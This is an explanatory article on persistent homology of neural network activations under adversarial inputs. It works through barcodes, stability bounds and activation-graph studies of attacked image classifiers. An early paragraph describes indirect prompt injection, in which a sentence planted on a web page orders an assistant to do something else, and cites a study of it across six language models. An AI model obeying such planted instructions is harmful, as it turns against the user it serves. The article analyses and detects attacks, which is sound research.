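# Topological changes in neural network activations under adversarial inputs, and whether they explain adversarial vulnerability

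## What does it mean for hidden activations to change shape?

An adversarial input is one deliberately altered or written to make a neural network err or do what an attacker wants. A clean input is one with no attack in it. Since 2017 researchers have used persistent homology, a method for measuring clusters and loops in data, to describe what happens inside a network under attack. The method comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies connectedness, holes and other properties that survive stretching and bending. Some of these researchers hope to recognise attacks by the marks they leave inside the network, and some go further and treat those marks as a reason attacks succeed. Both ideas depend on what exactly has a shape and which features of that shape the method measures.

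### Inputs, layers and activations

In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and attacked them with two methods. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change in pixel values that makes the network assign a different label. Projected gradient descent changes pixel values step by step in the direction that raises the network's error, while keeping the total change under a fixed cap. After an attack on an image of a 4, a person may still see a 4 while the network outputs 9.

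Attacks on language models usually take the form of text. An assistant that answers questions about documents receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one long prompt. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page on which someone has planted a sentence ordering the assistant to do something else. If the model follows that order, the attack has worked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker hides instructions in material the model processes for someone else, rather than addressing the model directly. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack on six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Its test set has more than 62,000 examples, each consisting of a user prompt and a retrieved block of text that may or may not contain an injected task.

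Digit classifiers and language models both compute in layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned weights, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. The numbers in the inner layers are the network's hidden activations. For one input, a layer's list of D numbers is an activation vector, which is a point in D-dimensional space. The digit networks of Gebhart and colleagues had four layers. Mistral 7B, one of the language models studied by Fay and colleagues, has 32, and D is typically 4,096 in models of this size. A language model computes a separate vector for each token (a word or word fragment). Fay and colleagues keep only the last token's vector because it aggregates information from the whole prompt.

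### What can have a shape

An activation cloud is the set of activation vectors that one layer produces for many inputs. For each layer, Fay and colleagues drew 64 random samples of clean prompts and 64 of poisoned prompts. Each sample held 4,096 prompts and gave one cloud.

An activation graph represents a whole network's response to a single input. Its nodes are the neurons, and its edges are the connections between neighbouring layers. Each edge's weight measures how strongly the input drives that connection. Gebhart and colleagues compute it from a neuron's activation and the connection's learned weight.

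Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, has several attention heads. For a given text, each head computes an attention map, a table of weights that relates every token to every other. *The Topological BERT* (2022) converts this map into a graph with the tokens as nodes. It uses a symmetric function to merge the two weights between each pair of tokens into one, and gives larger weights shorter distances.

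The object being measured determines whether a topological result can describe a single input or only a set of inputs. A single activation vector is one point, with no clusters that could merge or loops that could close, so an attack can't change its topology. A claim that adversarial inputs change the topology of an activation cloud therefore compares one set of inputs with another. Different prompts would have given different clouds, and the comparison doesn't show what happened to any one prompt. An activation graph or an attention map can support a claim about one input, because a single input supplies many nodes.

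In a separate analysis, Fay and colleagues build a cloud of D points from a single prompt. They plot each neuron as a point in the plane, with its activation in one layer as the horizontal coordinate and the activation of the same-numbered neuron in another layer as the vertical one. Because the points are neurons, a loop among them is a different kind of evidence from a loop among prompts.

### From distances to bars

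Even a large point cloud is only a set of separate points. Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024) note in *Fibers of point cloud persistence* that such a set by itself "has no interesting topology". It gains one only when someone chooses how close two points must be to count as connected. Persistent homology avoids this choice by going through all distances in turn.

To build the Vietoris–Rips complex at a distance threshold ε, we join every two points that lie at most ε apart. We then fill in the triangle between any three points that all lie within ε of one another, the solid tetrahedron between any four, and so on for larger groups. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) defines a finite set of points as belonging to the complex exactly when its diameter, the largest distance between any two of its members, is at most ε. As ε grows, the complex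 gains edges and triangles and never loses any. Topologists call such a growing family a filtration.

*A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (Mémoli and Singhal, 2019) gives an example with three points, where a and b are 0.4 apart, b and c are 0.6 apart, and a and c are 0.7 apart. At scales ε below 0.4, each point is its own cluster. At 0.4, a and b merge, and at 0.6, c joins them. A barcode shows this history as horizontal bars. Each point starts a bar at ε = 0, and when two clusters merge, one of their bars ends. One bar never ends, because some cluster always remains. The example therefore has two finite bars, of lengths 0.4 and 0.6, and one infinite bar. Bars for clusters are called 0-bars. A bar's birth is the scale at which it starts, its death is the scale at which it ends, and its persistence is the difference.

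The remaining edge, of length 0.7, merges no components. It closes a ring through a, b and c, but the triangle between them fills in at the same moment, so no hole opens. With more points, a ring of edges can surround a hole that triangles don't yet cover. A 1-bar is born when such a hole appears and dies when triangles have covered it. Hollow cavities give 2-bars, and higher-dimensional holes give 3-bars and beyond, though few studies of neural networks go that far. Fay and colleagues stop at loops. The computation grows steeply with dimension, since a cloud of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million pairs, 11.4 billion possible triangles and trillions of possible tetrahedra.

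At any fixed ε, the Betti number β₀ is the number of clusters, and β₁ is the number of independent unfilled loops. Both can be computed with linear algebra. A complex with V points, E edges and β₀ clusters has E − V + β₀ independent loops of edges. Subtracting the number of independent loops that triangles fill gives β₁.

However, counting loops separately at each scale does not show which loops persist from one scale to the next. Suppose that β₁ is 1, 2 and 1 at three successive scales. One loop may have lasted throughout while a second appeared only at the middle scale. Or the first loop may have lasted for the first two scales and the second for the last two. Mémoli and Singhal use an algebraic version of this example to show that the sequence of counts does not determine the history. The barcode distinguishes the two histories because it tracks each loop across scales.

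Graphs need a small adjustment because their edge weights measure strength, not distance. The adjustment varies, so a "long bar" has a different meaning in each setting. Gebhart and colleagues add the edges of an activation graph from strongest to weakest and track only clusters. For attention maps, *The Topological BERT* converts weights into distances, as described above, while *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2021) removes edges whose weight is below a rising threshold, so its graph breaks apart as the threshold rises.

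### Four corners of a square

Suppose four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The shortest distances between points are the sides, and the two diagonals have length √2, or about 1.414.

For ε below 1, no points are connected, so β₀ is 4. At ε = 1, all four sides appear. Three of them are enough to connect the points, so three 0-bars end, each with length 1, and the fourth 0-bar never ends. The fourth side closes a ring. With four points, four edges and one cluster, the formula gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 ring, and there are no triangles yet, so β₁ is 1. At ε = √2, the two diagonals are added, which gives six edges and 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 independent rings. All four possible triangles also fill in, and three of them are independent, which is enough to fill all three rings, so β₁ drops to 0. The barcode therefore has a single 1-bar, which runs from 1 to √2 and has a persistence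 of about 0.414.

Doubling all coordinates leaves the figure a square but doubles every bar, so the three finite 0-bars have length 2 and the loop runs from 2 to 2√2. An attack that scaled all activations up by the same factor would also lengthen every bar, and a researcher who looked only at raw bar lengths would wrongly report a change in topology. The loop's ratio of death to birth helps distinguish scaling from a change in shape, because it is √2 both before and after the doubling.

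| Cloud | Finite 0-bars | Mean 0-bar death | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | three of length 1 | 1 | from 1 to 1.414 |
| Square with doubled coordinates | three of length 2 | 2 | from 2 to 2.828 |
| Four points in a row, 1 apart | three of length 1 | 1 | none |
| Unit square with a fifth point at its centre | four of length 0.707 | 0.707 | none |

In the last row, adding one input at the centre shortens the 0-bars and removes the loop. The centre lies about 0.707 from every corner, so it connects all of them before any side appears. When the sides appear, at ε = 1, each forms a triangle with the centre that fills in at once. Clouds are therefore comparable only if they contain the same number of points, as those of Fay and colleagues do, and even then a few unusual prompts can affect the result.

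Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, give another reason to prefer the ratio of death to birth over the length. Outliers can produce a very large loop whose lifetime is long in absolute terms but short relative to its birth, so its ratio stays low. They also conjecture, based on many simulations and some real data, that after a suitable transformation the ratios of accidental loops follow one universal distribution, whatever process generated the points. If that is right, one can compute a p-value for each loop and so separate structure from chance. The argument covers loops and higher-dimensional holes but not clusters, because all 0-bars are born at zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. *Cluster-Persistence for Weighted Graphs* (2023) stresses that 0-bars share this birth time, then introduces a different filtration. To compare 0-bars across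 clouds of different size, one has to rescale the clouds first.

Bar lengths can also differ between papers because some index the complex by the distance between points and others by the radius of a ball around each point. Two balls touch when the radius is half the distance, so using the radius halves every bar length. *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (Atienza, Gonzalez-Diaz and Rucco, 2017) uses the radius, which gives the same unit square 0-bars of length 0.5 instead of 1.

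To compare barcodes, Fay and colleagues condense each one into 41 summary numbers, including averages of births, deaths and lengths, the number of bars, and the persistent entropy. Persistent entropy measures how evenly a barcode's total length is divided among its bars. If bar i has length ℓᵢ and pᵢ is ℓᵢ divided by the sum of all lengths, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is log 3, or about 1.10, for the three equal 0-bars of the square, and 0 for the single loop. Doubling the coordinates doesn't change the entropy, because each bar keeps the same share of the total length.

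The entropy does depend on the number of bars, though. With n bars it lies between 0 and log n, as Atienza and colleagues note, and it reaches log n when all bars are equally long. A hundred equal bars have an entropy of 4.61 and fifty have an entropy of 3.91, although the two sets are equally even. If an attack reduces both the number of loops and their entropy, the drop in entropy may largely reflect the smaller number of loops.

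### Why 0-bars measure spacing

Cluster bars can also be described by a much older procedure, which Joseph Kruskal published in 1956 as a way to find a minimum spanning tree, the network of edges that connects all points with the smallest possible total length. The procedure goes through all pairs of points in order of increasing distance. If the two points are in different clusters, it keeps the edge between them and merges the clusters; otherwise it skips the pair. A tree on n points has n − 1 edges.

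As the threshold ε grows, it goes through the same list in the same order. Each edge that Kruskal's procedure keeps merges two clusters, and each merger ends one 0-bar at a scale equal to the length of that edge. The deaths of the finite 0-bars are therefore the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) contains a formal version of this argument. When several distances are equal, there may be more than one minimum spanning tree. In the square, for example, any three sides form one. All the minimum spanning trees have the same collection of edge lengths, and the proof in *TopoSteer* (2026) covers this case. In single-linkage clustering, the same numbers are the heights at which clusters merge, as noted in *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026).

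The link between 0-bars and the spanning tree also holds for attention maps. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2022) uses the summed length of the 0-bars as a feature of a sentence and equates it with the total edge weight of the spanning tree. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) treats constructing the 0-bars as equivalent to running Kruskal's algorithm.

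The mean death of the finite 0-bars is therefore the total length of the minimum spanning tree divided by n − 1. This is an average gap between neighbours, which can be computed without any topology. A rise in it means that the points have moved apart, either because the whole cloud has grown or because its points have spread more evenly. The "topological compression" that Fay and colleagues report under attack includes a rise in this mean, so their compressed clouds are in that respect more spread out.

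We can learn little about how points are arranged from their average gap. In the table above, the square and the row of four points have identical 0-bars, and only the loop distinguishes their barcodes. In a real cloud of 4,096 points, the finite 0-bars preserve only 4,095 of the 8,386,560 pairwise distances. The 1-bars add more information, but usually not enough to reconstruct the cloud. Beers and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much remains undetermined. If n points in general position in d dimensions have a complete barcode, in all degrees, with k distinct finite endpoints, then the clouds with exactly the same barcode form a family with at least nd − k + 1 dimensions. Some of these dimensions come from moving or rotating the whole cloud, which never alters its barcode. The rest come from changes in how the points are arranged. Equal barcodes are therefore weak evidence that an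 attack has left the activations where they were.

### How far a bar can move

Small movements of the points are guaranteed to cause only small changes in the barcode, as measured by the bottleneck distance. A matching pairs bars of one barcode with bars of the other and may leave some unpaired. The score of a pair is the difference between the births or the difference between the deaths, whichever is larger, and the score of an unpaired bar is half its length. A matching's score is the largest of these, and the bottleneck distance is the lowest score of any matching.

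In the two squares, pairing a 0-bar of length 1 with one of length 2 gives a difference of 1. No other matching of the 0-bars gives a smaller maximum difference, so their bottleneck distance is 1. Pairing the loops would give about 1.414, the difference between their deaths. Leaving both unpaired gives smaller values, 0.207 for the small loop and 0.414 for the large one, so the distance between the two loop barcodes is the larger of these, 0.414.

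Now let x₁, …, xₙ be the clean activations of n inputs in one layer, and let y₁, …, yₙ be the activations of the same inputs after an attack. Suppose that no activation has moved by more than δ. To get from yᵢ to yⱼ one can go by way of xᵢ and xⱼ, and the triangle inequality gives

‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖ + ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + ‖xⱼ − yⱼ‖ ≤ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + 2δ.

The same argument works with x and y exchanged, so no pairwise distance changes by more than 2δ. Every edge and triangle in the clean cloud at scale ε is therefore also in the attacked cloud at scale ε + 2δ, and vice versa.

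For clusters, it follows immediately that if the clean cloud has at most m clusters at scale ε, the attacked cloud has at most m at scale ε + 2δ. If the deaths in each cloud are sorted by size, deaths at the same position in the two lists differ by at most 2δ. Loops take more work, because one must show that a loop in one cloud corresponds to a loop in the other. Chazal and colleagues give a general theorem that the bottleneck distance is at most the largest change in any pairwise distance, under the correspondence between the two sets that minimizes this change. By the bound just derived, the bottleneck distance is therefore at most 2δ. Matched bars have endpoints within 2δ of each other, and unmatched bars are at most 4δ long.

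The loop in the unit square has a persistence of 0.414. To remove it, an attack must move some corner by at least a quarter of that, about 0.104.

In the guarantee, δ measures how far activations move at the layer under study, not how much the input changes, and a change too small to notice in the pixels may grow as it passes through the network. The theorem also implies that if the barcodes of the clean and attacked clouds are a bottleneck distance of η apart, at least one activation has moved by η/2 or more. This inference requires a pairing between the points of the two clouds, which attacked images have because each is made from an original. Two unrelated collections of prompts have no natural pairing, and a large difference between their barcodes may only reflect differences between the texts.

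Activations can move a long way without changing the barcode. If all four corners of the square shift by 100 units in the same direction, the barcode stays the same. An attack that pushed every activation the same way, across the boundary between one output and another, could change every answer a classifier gives without changing the barcode.

The stability guarantee is stronger for some summary statistics than for others. The mean death of the 0-bars moves by at most 2δ, as does each individual death. Atienza and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for persistent entropy. Small movements cause small changes, but how small the movement must be depends on the number of bars and their total length. The number of 1-bars has no such guarantee. The theorem does not limit how many 1-bars of length 4δ or less can appear or disappear, and a slight disturbance can create or destroy any number of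 them.

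## How does an adversarial image change the activation graph of a classifier?

Nearly all measurements of activation graphs under attack were made between 2017 and 2022, on image classifiers that were small by the standards of the time. Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, introduced the graph as a way to detect adversarial images of digits. In 2019, they and Hylton used it to study what changes inside a network when an attack changes its answer.

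### How the graph is built

Take one image, and let hᵤ be the activation of neuron u. If w is the learned weight of the connection from u to a neuron v in the next layer, that connection becomes an edge with weight

φ(u, v) = |w · hᵤ|.

The product w · hᵤ is what u adds to the sum that v computes. In the first layer, hᵤ is the brightness of a pixel. Taking the absolute value of the product gives a large negative contribution the same weight as an equally large positive one. A connection whose weight is zero drops out of the graph.

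A convolutional layer applies the same small filter of weights at every position in the image. *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks* (Gebhart and Schrater, 2019), an earlier version of the study with Hylton, unrolls this operation so that each position gets its own edges. Each filter weight then appears in the graph many times, multiplied by a different activation each time.

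Edges enter the graph from strongest to weakest, and each neuron enters with its first edge. An edge between two new neurons starts a cluster and its bar. When two clusters merge, the younger one's bar ends. A neuron whose first edge connects it to an existing cluster doesn't start a bar. Gebhart and Schrater ignore loops because they see no clear meaning for them in a classifier.

Two images can produce the same barcode through entirely different neurons. To preserve that difference, they trace each bar back to the neurons and edges that formed its cluster. Together, these neurons and edges make up the image's persistent subgraph, which most of their experiments use instead of the barcode.

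### A network with five neurons

Suppose a network has two input pixels, a and b, two hidden neurons, c and d, and one output neuron, o. The hidden neurons use ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A positive output means "4" and a negative output means "9".

In the clean image, pixel a is 1 and pixel b is 0 (black). With the weights in the table, c = 2, d = 1 and the output is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, so the network classifies the image as a "4". The attack raises b to 0.4, which changes c to 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and d to 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. The output becomes 1.44 − 2.64 = −1.2, so the network classifies the image as a "9".

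| Connection | Learned weight | Edge weight, clean | Edge weight, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| c to o | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| a to c | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| d to o | −1.2 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| a to d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b to d | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| b to c | −2 | 0 | 0.8 |

For the clean image, neurons c and o form a cluster at 2.4. Neuron a joins it at 2 and neuron d at 1.2. The last edge closes a ring. There is one bar, which never ends, and neuron b stays outside the graph.

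For the attacked image, d and o form a cluster at 2.64, and a and c form another at 2. The edge from c to o joins the two clusters at 1.44, so the bar for the younger cluster, a and c, has length 2 − 1.44 = 0.56. Neuron b joins at 1.2, and the remaining two edges close rings. The attack has added a bar, a neuron and two edges.

The new edges can appear even when the answer stays the same. Raising b to only 0.1 adds both of them and leaves the output positive, at 0.6. The edge from d to o, which pushes the output towards "9", was already in the clean graph and only became stronger.

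### The true class in the attacked graph

Gebhart and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures in the same format. They also trained a variant of AlexNet, a larger image classifier from 2012, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They attacked all the networks with the Carlini–Wagner method and projected gradient descent (PGD), and kept only the attacked images that the networks misclassified.

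They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with a boundary, on the persistent subgraphs of clean images. Given the subgraphs of adversarial images, the SVM correctly identified the true class in 70.3% to 83.4% of cases. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, and the networks scored 0% by design. These figures cover only the small networks because the paper gives none for AlexNet.

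This result looks stronger than it is because the SVM was trained on the clean originals of the attacked images, so each test image was a slightly altered copy of a training image. In the earlier version, an SVM using the subgraphs of a network with two convolutional layers correctly classified 83.2% of unseen clean Fashion-MNIST images, but 96.6% of images attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method. An attack shouldn't make images easier to classify, so at least part of the recovery must come from the resemblance between each attacked image and its original.

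The same explanation fits a pattern that Gebhart and Schrater found surprising, that the SVM did better on refined attacks than on crude ones. In the same network, it recovered only 64.8% of images to which they had added random noise until the network misclassified them. Refined attacks change an image less, so it stays closer to the copy in the training data.

Still, the SVM rarely chose the wrong class that the attack made the network predict. The rate was 0.7% for Carlini–Wagner images in that network, but reached 40.3% in the worst combination of network and attack. An attacked image's graph usually remains more similar to the graphs of its original class than to those of the class the network now predicts. Some of that similarity may come directly from the pixels, which are part of the graph. An SVM trained on the pixels alone would show how much the hidden layers contribute.

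### Where the extra edges come from

Most adversarial images had more edges in their persistent subgraphs than the clean originals. The shares were 100% and 89% for two small networks and 80% for AlexNet. (The paper prints the same network name beside the first two figures. The 89% presumably belongs to the version with sigmoid activations, which appears in the accompanying plots.)

Gebhart and colleagues tested whether these edges imitate the target class. They took the edges present only after the attack and looked for them in the subgraphs of all the other clean images. If an attack that turns a 4 into a 9 works by adding the internal pattern of a 9, clean 9s should contain the added edges more often than other digits do, and the similarities should form visible blocks when arranged by class. They found no such match with the target class.

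On MNIST, however, most of the extra edges may simply come from background pixels. These pixels are exactly black, so they have value 0 and no edges. Any change that lightens them brings them into the graph, as happened to b in the example.

The neuron counts in the earlier version support this explanation. Its simplest network has 1,100 neurons, counting the 784 input pixels and layers of 256, 50 and 10. The persistent subgraph of a clean image had 457 neurons on average. If it includes all 316 neurons beyond the input layer, it also includes about 141 pixels, a plausible number for a pen stroke. After a Carlini–Wagner attack, the subgraph had exactly 1,100 neurons for every image. The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh t + 1) for some number t, which is never exactly 0, so no pixel remains black.

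The result for random noise also fits this explanation. About half of the random changes to black pixels are negative, and clipping to the permitted range makes those pixels black again. The expected count is therefore 316 + 141 + 643/2, or about 779 neurons, which is close to the 765 that Gebhart and Schrater measured.

| MNIST image | Neurons, simplest network | Mean eigenvalue | Neurons, convolutional network | Mean eigenvalue |
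|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 457 | 0.18 | 1,825 | 0.82 |
| Attacked with L-BFGS | 708 | 0.12 | 3,285 | 0.48 |
| Attacked with PGD | 813 | 0.10 | 3,433 | 0.46 |
| Attacked with Carlini–Wagner | 1,100 | 0.07 | 3,724 | 0.39 |
| Noise until misclassified | 765 | 0.14 | 3,387 | 0.85 |

L-BFGS in the table is an older attack that also searches for a small change. The convolutional network has 784 + 2,880 + 50 + 10 = 3,724 neurons, so the activation graph under the Carlini–Wagner attack again included all of them.

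The eigenvalues come from the Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which neurons in the subgraph share an edge and how strong that edge is. Gebhart and Schrater interpret the lower mean under attack as fragmentation, in which activity breaks into loosely connected pieces. But the eigenvalues of a Laplacian always add up to twice the total edge weight, so their mean is twice that weight divided by the number of neurons, and it falls whenever the same weight is spread over more neurons.

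That is roughly what happened. Multiplying the mean eigenvalue by the number of neurons gives about 1,500 for clean images in the convolutional network, and between 1,450 and 1,580 for the three attacks. In all five networks that Gebhart and Schrater tested, this product stayed within about 10% of its clean value under every attack. The products are approximate because they use rounded averages, but they suggest that fragmentation explains little of the drop. For the noisy images, the product is almost 2,900. Noise strong enough to fool the network therefore adds much more edge weight than the attacks, which add very little.

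This also weakens the evidence against imitation. Clean 9s have black backgrounds too, so edges that begin at background pixels couldn't have matched them. The test also counts only new edges, but an attack can imitate a class by strengthening existing ones, as with the edge from d to o. The AlexNet result is harder to dismiss because colour photographs contain few perfectly black pixels, so the background is unlikely to account for the 80% of images that gained edges.

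### Random noise of the same size

The noise in the table is a poor control because it had to grow until the network made a mistake. For a better control, Gebhart and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each original image until the result was as far from the original, in Euclidean distance, as the adversarial image was. They then compared the persistent subgraphs of the clean, noisy and adversarial versions.

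This control could separate the effect of an attack from that of any small disturbance, but the comparison appears only as a plot, without numbers. The shares of 100%, 89% and 80% compare attacked images with clean ones, so they can't be used to separate the two effects. On MNIST, noise of the same size as the attack would probably add edges too, because it also lightens the background.

In one network, the distance between the barcodes of a clean image and its Carlini–Wagner version grew almost in proportion to the largest change in any pixel. The graph seems to change gradually as the disturbance grows, with no sudden jump when the label flips.

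### Altered structure instead of imitation

Gebhart and colleagues conclude that an attack alters the dominant activation structures produced by the original image and does not build those of the adversarial class. They think the patterns a network uses to represent a class are too sparse over the space of possible images, so an image slightly different from the training examples may activate the right pattern too weakly to be classified correctly, even though much of the pattern remains.

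The earlier version gave a different explanation, in which an attack succeeds by moving the features that identify a class into "holes". A hole is a set of activations to which a neuron responds with zero, so anything they encode about the image doesn't reach later layers. These holes are different from the loops of persistent homology, which the study never measured. Gebhart and Schrater expected adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, to leave fewer holes. They also expected networks such as ResNet, whose extra connections let activations skip layers, to be more robust. They tested neither prediction, and the abstract of the published version no longer mentions holes.

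The remaining claim is more modest, and the evidence for it is mixed. The SVM results show that traces of the original class persist, although the SVM had been trained on the original images. The evidence against imitation comes mainly from AlexNet, because the test was nearly uninformative for digits on a black background.

### Under-optimized edges

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, adopt the activation graph and look for the source of adversarial vulnerability in the network's spare capacity. Because removing most of a trained network's weights often doesn't reduce its accuracy, they infer that information from clean images flows along a few "highway" edges. They propose that information from adversarial images spreads over "under-optimized" edges, which training never made useful.

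They identify such an edge by comparing its weight before and after training:

magnitude increase = |trained weight| − |initial weight|.

In each layer they study, they keep only the fraction q of edges with the lowest values. They set q to 2.5% for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and to 30% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where they use only the last convolutional and linear layers. This selection depends only on the network, so they use the same edges for every image. They weight these edges by |w · hᵤ| and compute the barcode of clusters as before.

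The name "under-optimized" doesn't quite fit the criterion. An edge that training didn't change scores 0, while one that training weakened scores below 0 and so ranks as more under-optimized. When q is as low as 2.5%, most of the selected edges are probably weakened ones. For CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes, the researchers used a ready-made network and didn't have its initial weights, so they selected edges by small final weight instead, which is a different property.

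Clean and adversarial images produced different barcodes on the selected edges. For LeNet on MNIST, the number of bars was enough to tell many of them apart, and a detector that used the full barcodes also worked on larger networks. In a toy task with 3 × 3 pixel images, clean images of both classes had nearly the same barcode, with points in two tight clusters. The points for attacked images were scattered, and one attacked image had a bar unlike any from either class.

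To show that the choice of edges matters, Goibert and colleagues repeated the detection experiment on CIFAR-10 with well-optimized edges, and the detector did worse. Under-optimized edges therefore carry more information about whether an image is adversarial, but this doesn't mean they cause the error.

They did not test a network with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. They use points on a circle to illustrate the claim that barcodes resist random noise but not adversarial noise, and the "adversarial" version has one point placed far from its proper position. The stability theorem gives the same guarantee for random and deliberate movements of the same size, so the illustration mainly shows that one large displacement affects the barcode more than several small ones.

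### Does removing the edges remove the weakness?

A test of cause has to change the edges and see whether attacks become harder. Goibert and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. In a ReLU network, the sensitivity of output k to pixel j is a sum over all active paths between them:

∂gₖ/∂xⱼ = Σ W(α),

where W(α) is the product of the learned weights along path α. Fewer active paths mean fewer terms. If the sum shrinks, the attacker needs a larger change in the pixel to obtain the same change in the output.

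In the five-neuron network, two paths lead from b to the output. Their products are −2 × 1.2 = −2.4 and 3 × (−1.2) = −3.6, which sum to a sensitivity of −6. Raising b by 0.4 therefore lowers the output by 2.4, from 1.2 to −1.2. Removing both edges at b would make this attack impossible.

But terms with opposite signs can cancel. The paths from a contribute 2.4 and −1.2, a total of 1.2. Without the edge from a to d, only 2.4 remains, and the output is twice as sensitive to a. Pruning can therefore make a network easier or harder to attack, depending on the weights, so its effect has to be measured.

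In a single experiment, the researchers pruned under-optimized edges from a LeNet trained on MNIST and attacked the pruned versions with PGD. Some degree of pruning appeared to help, with the best results at about 67%. The researchers say only that pruning "might be helpful" and describe the wider evidence on sparse networks and robustness as unclear.

One network and one attack can't support a causal claim about classifiers in general. The experiment also needed a control that removed the same number of other edges. It followed Frankle and Carbin's lottery-ticket protocol, which resets the surviving weights and retrains them, so any gain in a pruned network could come from the retraining or from having fewer parameters. The abstract's claim that under-optimized edges are a source of adversarial vulnerability is therefore stronger than the experiment supports.

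### Are these the same edges?

Gebhart and colleagues look at the whole graph and let each image determine which edges belong to its persistent subgraph, whereas Goibert and colleagues choose a set of edges in advance and measure how strongly each image activates them. Goibert and colleagues consider this the main difference between the two methods and regard both as useful.

Some edges would satisfy both descriptions. Suppose pixel b lies in a corner that is black in every training image. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so b's weights, 3 and −2, would keep their initial values. An attack that lightens b would then add two edges that training never improved. This happens only where each pixel has its own weights, as in the simplest MNIST network. In LeNet and ResNet, the first layer reuses its filters across the image, so a black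 corner doesn't leave any weight untrained.

In their 2017 experiments, Gebhart and Schrater found that the persistent subgraphs of adversarial digits had a lower average edge weight than those of clean ones. This is compatible with an overlap and also with the idea of diffuse activity over weak edges. The surplus of edges was clear when they kept only clusters with a persistence above about 0.1, but it faded when they lowered that threshold.

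A simple, direct check would be to look up how much training had increased the weights of the edges that appear under attack. Neither paper reports this. To be informative, the check would also need to include the edges that appear under noise of the same size.

The accounts differ more on what attacks can do. Gebhart and colleagues deny that attacks add the structure of the target class. Goibert and colleagues allow for two kinds of attack, one that exploits real but fragile features of the target class and one that uses directions unrelated to it. They expect the second kind to dominate in ordinary networks and the first to remain possible after pruning. The accounts also suggest different remedies. Removing idle edges should help if they cause the weakness, but if the cause is that class patterns are too sparse over the space of images, it is not obvious why pruning would make them denser.

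### Since 2022

No one appears to have repeated either study on a large modern image classifier. Goibert and colleagues published theirs as a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and left further work on pruning for later.

One obstacle is the memory and computing time the method needs. Two layers of 100 and 10 neurons have 1,000 edges between them, while two layers of 4,096 have about 16.8 million, and the computation must be repeated for every image. Gebhart and Schrater said in 2019 that their method did not scale in memory or computing time. Goibert and colleagues made the computation manageable for ResNets on small images by selecting a fraction of the edges.

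*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still weights edges by the same product of learned weight and activation, but builds a separate graph for each pair of neighbouring layers. The method is meant to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

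## What happens to class clusters, layer by layer, when inputs are attacked?

An activation cloud can show whether a network keeps the images of a class together and apart from other classes, which the activation graph of a single image cannot. A trained classifier changes this arrangement from layer to layer even without an attack, so this section starts with clean inputs.

### How a trained classifier simplifies its classes

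In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked the clusters and holes of each class through every layer. They generated three two-class datasets with known topology. In the first, one class fills nine separate disks and the other fills the rest of a larger disk around them, so the first class starts with nine clusters (β₀ = 9) and the second with one cluster and nine holes (β₀ = 1, β₁ = 9). In the second dataset, nine pairs of solid rings interlock like links of a chain, with one ring of each pair in each class. The third has nine sets of nested shapes, each with a sphere of one class between a ball and a larger sphere of the other.

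For nearly all tests, Naitzat and colleagues trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers, until the networks made no errors on the training points and almost none on new ones. Euclidean distances in different layers are hard to compare because layers stretch some regions and shrink others. They therefore linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the smallest number of links between them, which doesn't change if all coordinates are doubled.

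Each class nearly always ended as a single cluster without holes. The early layers mostly moved and stretched the data, and most of the topological change came later. Shallower networks made the same change in their last few layers. The interlocked rings were the hardest feature to remove, and some loops persisted across many layers.

Networks with ReLU simplified the topology of their classes fastest. Those with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped function, were slowest and sometimes increased the Betti numbers for a few layers. Naitzat and colleagues explain the difference by whether the activation function is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse, which can't change topology. Tanh is a homeomorphism onto its range, so they attribute its effect on topology to rounding errors. ReLU isn't one-to-one, so it can map a complicated part of a class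 to a single point.

This can't be the whole explanation, because leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with 0, is also a homeomorphism and still simplified the classes faster than tanh. The measurement may account for part of the effect. A homeomorphism can squeeze the gap between two clusters until nearest-neighbour links cross it, and the finite sample is then counted as one cluster although the underlying shape still has two.

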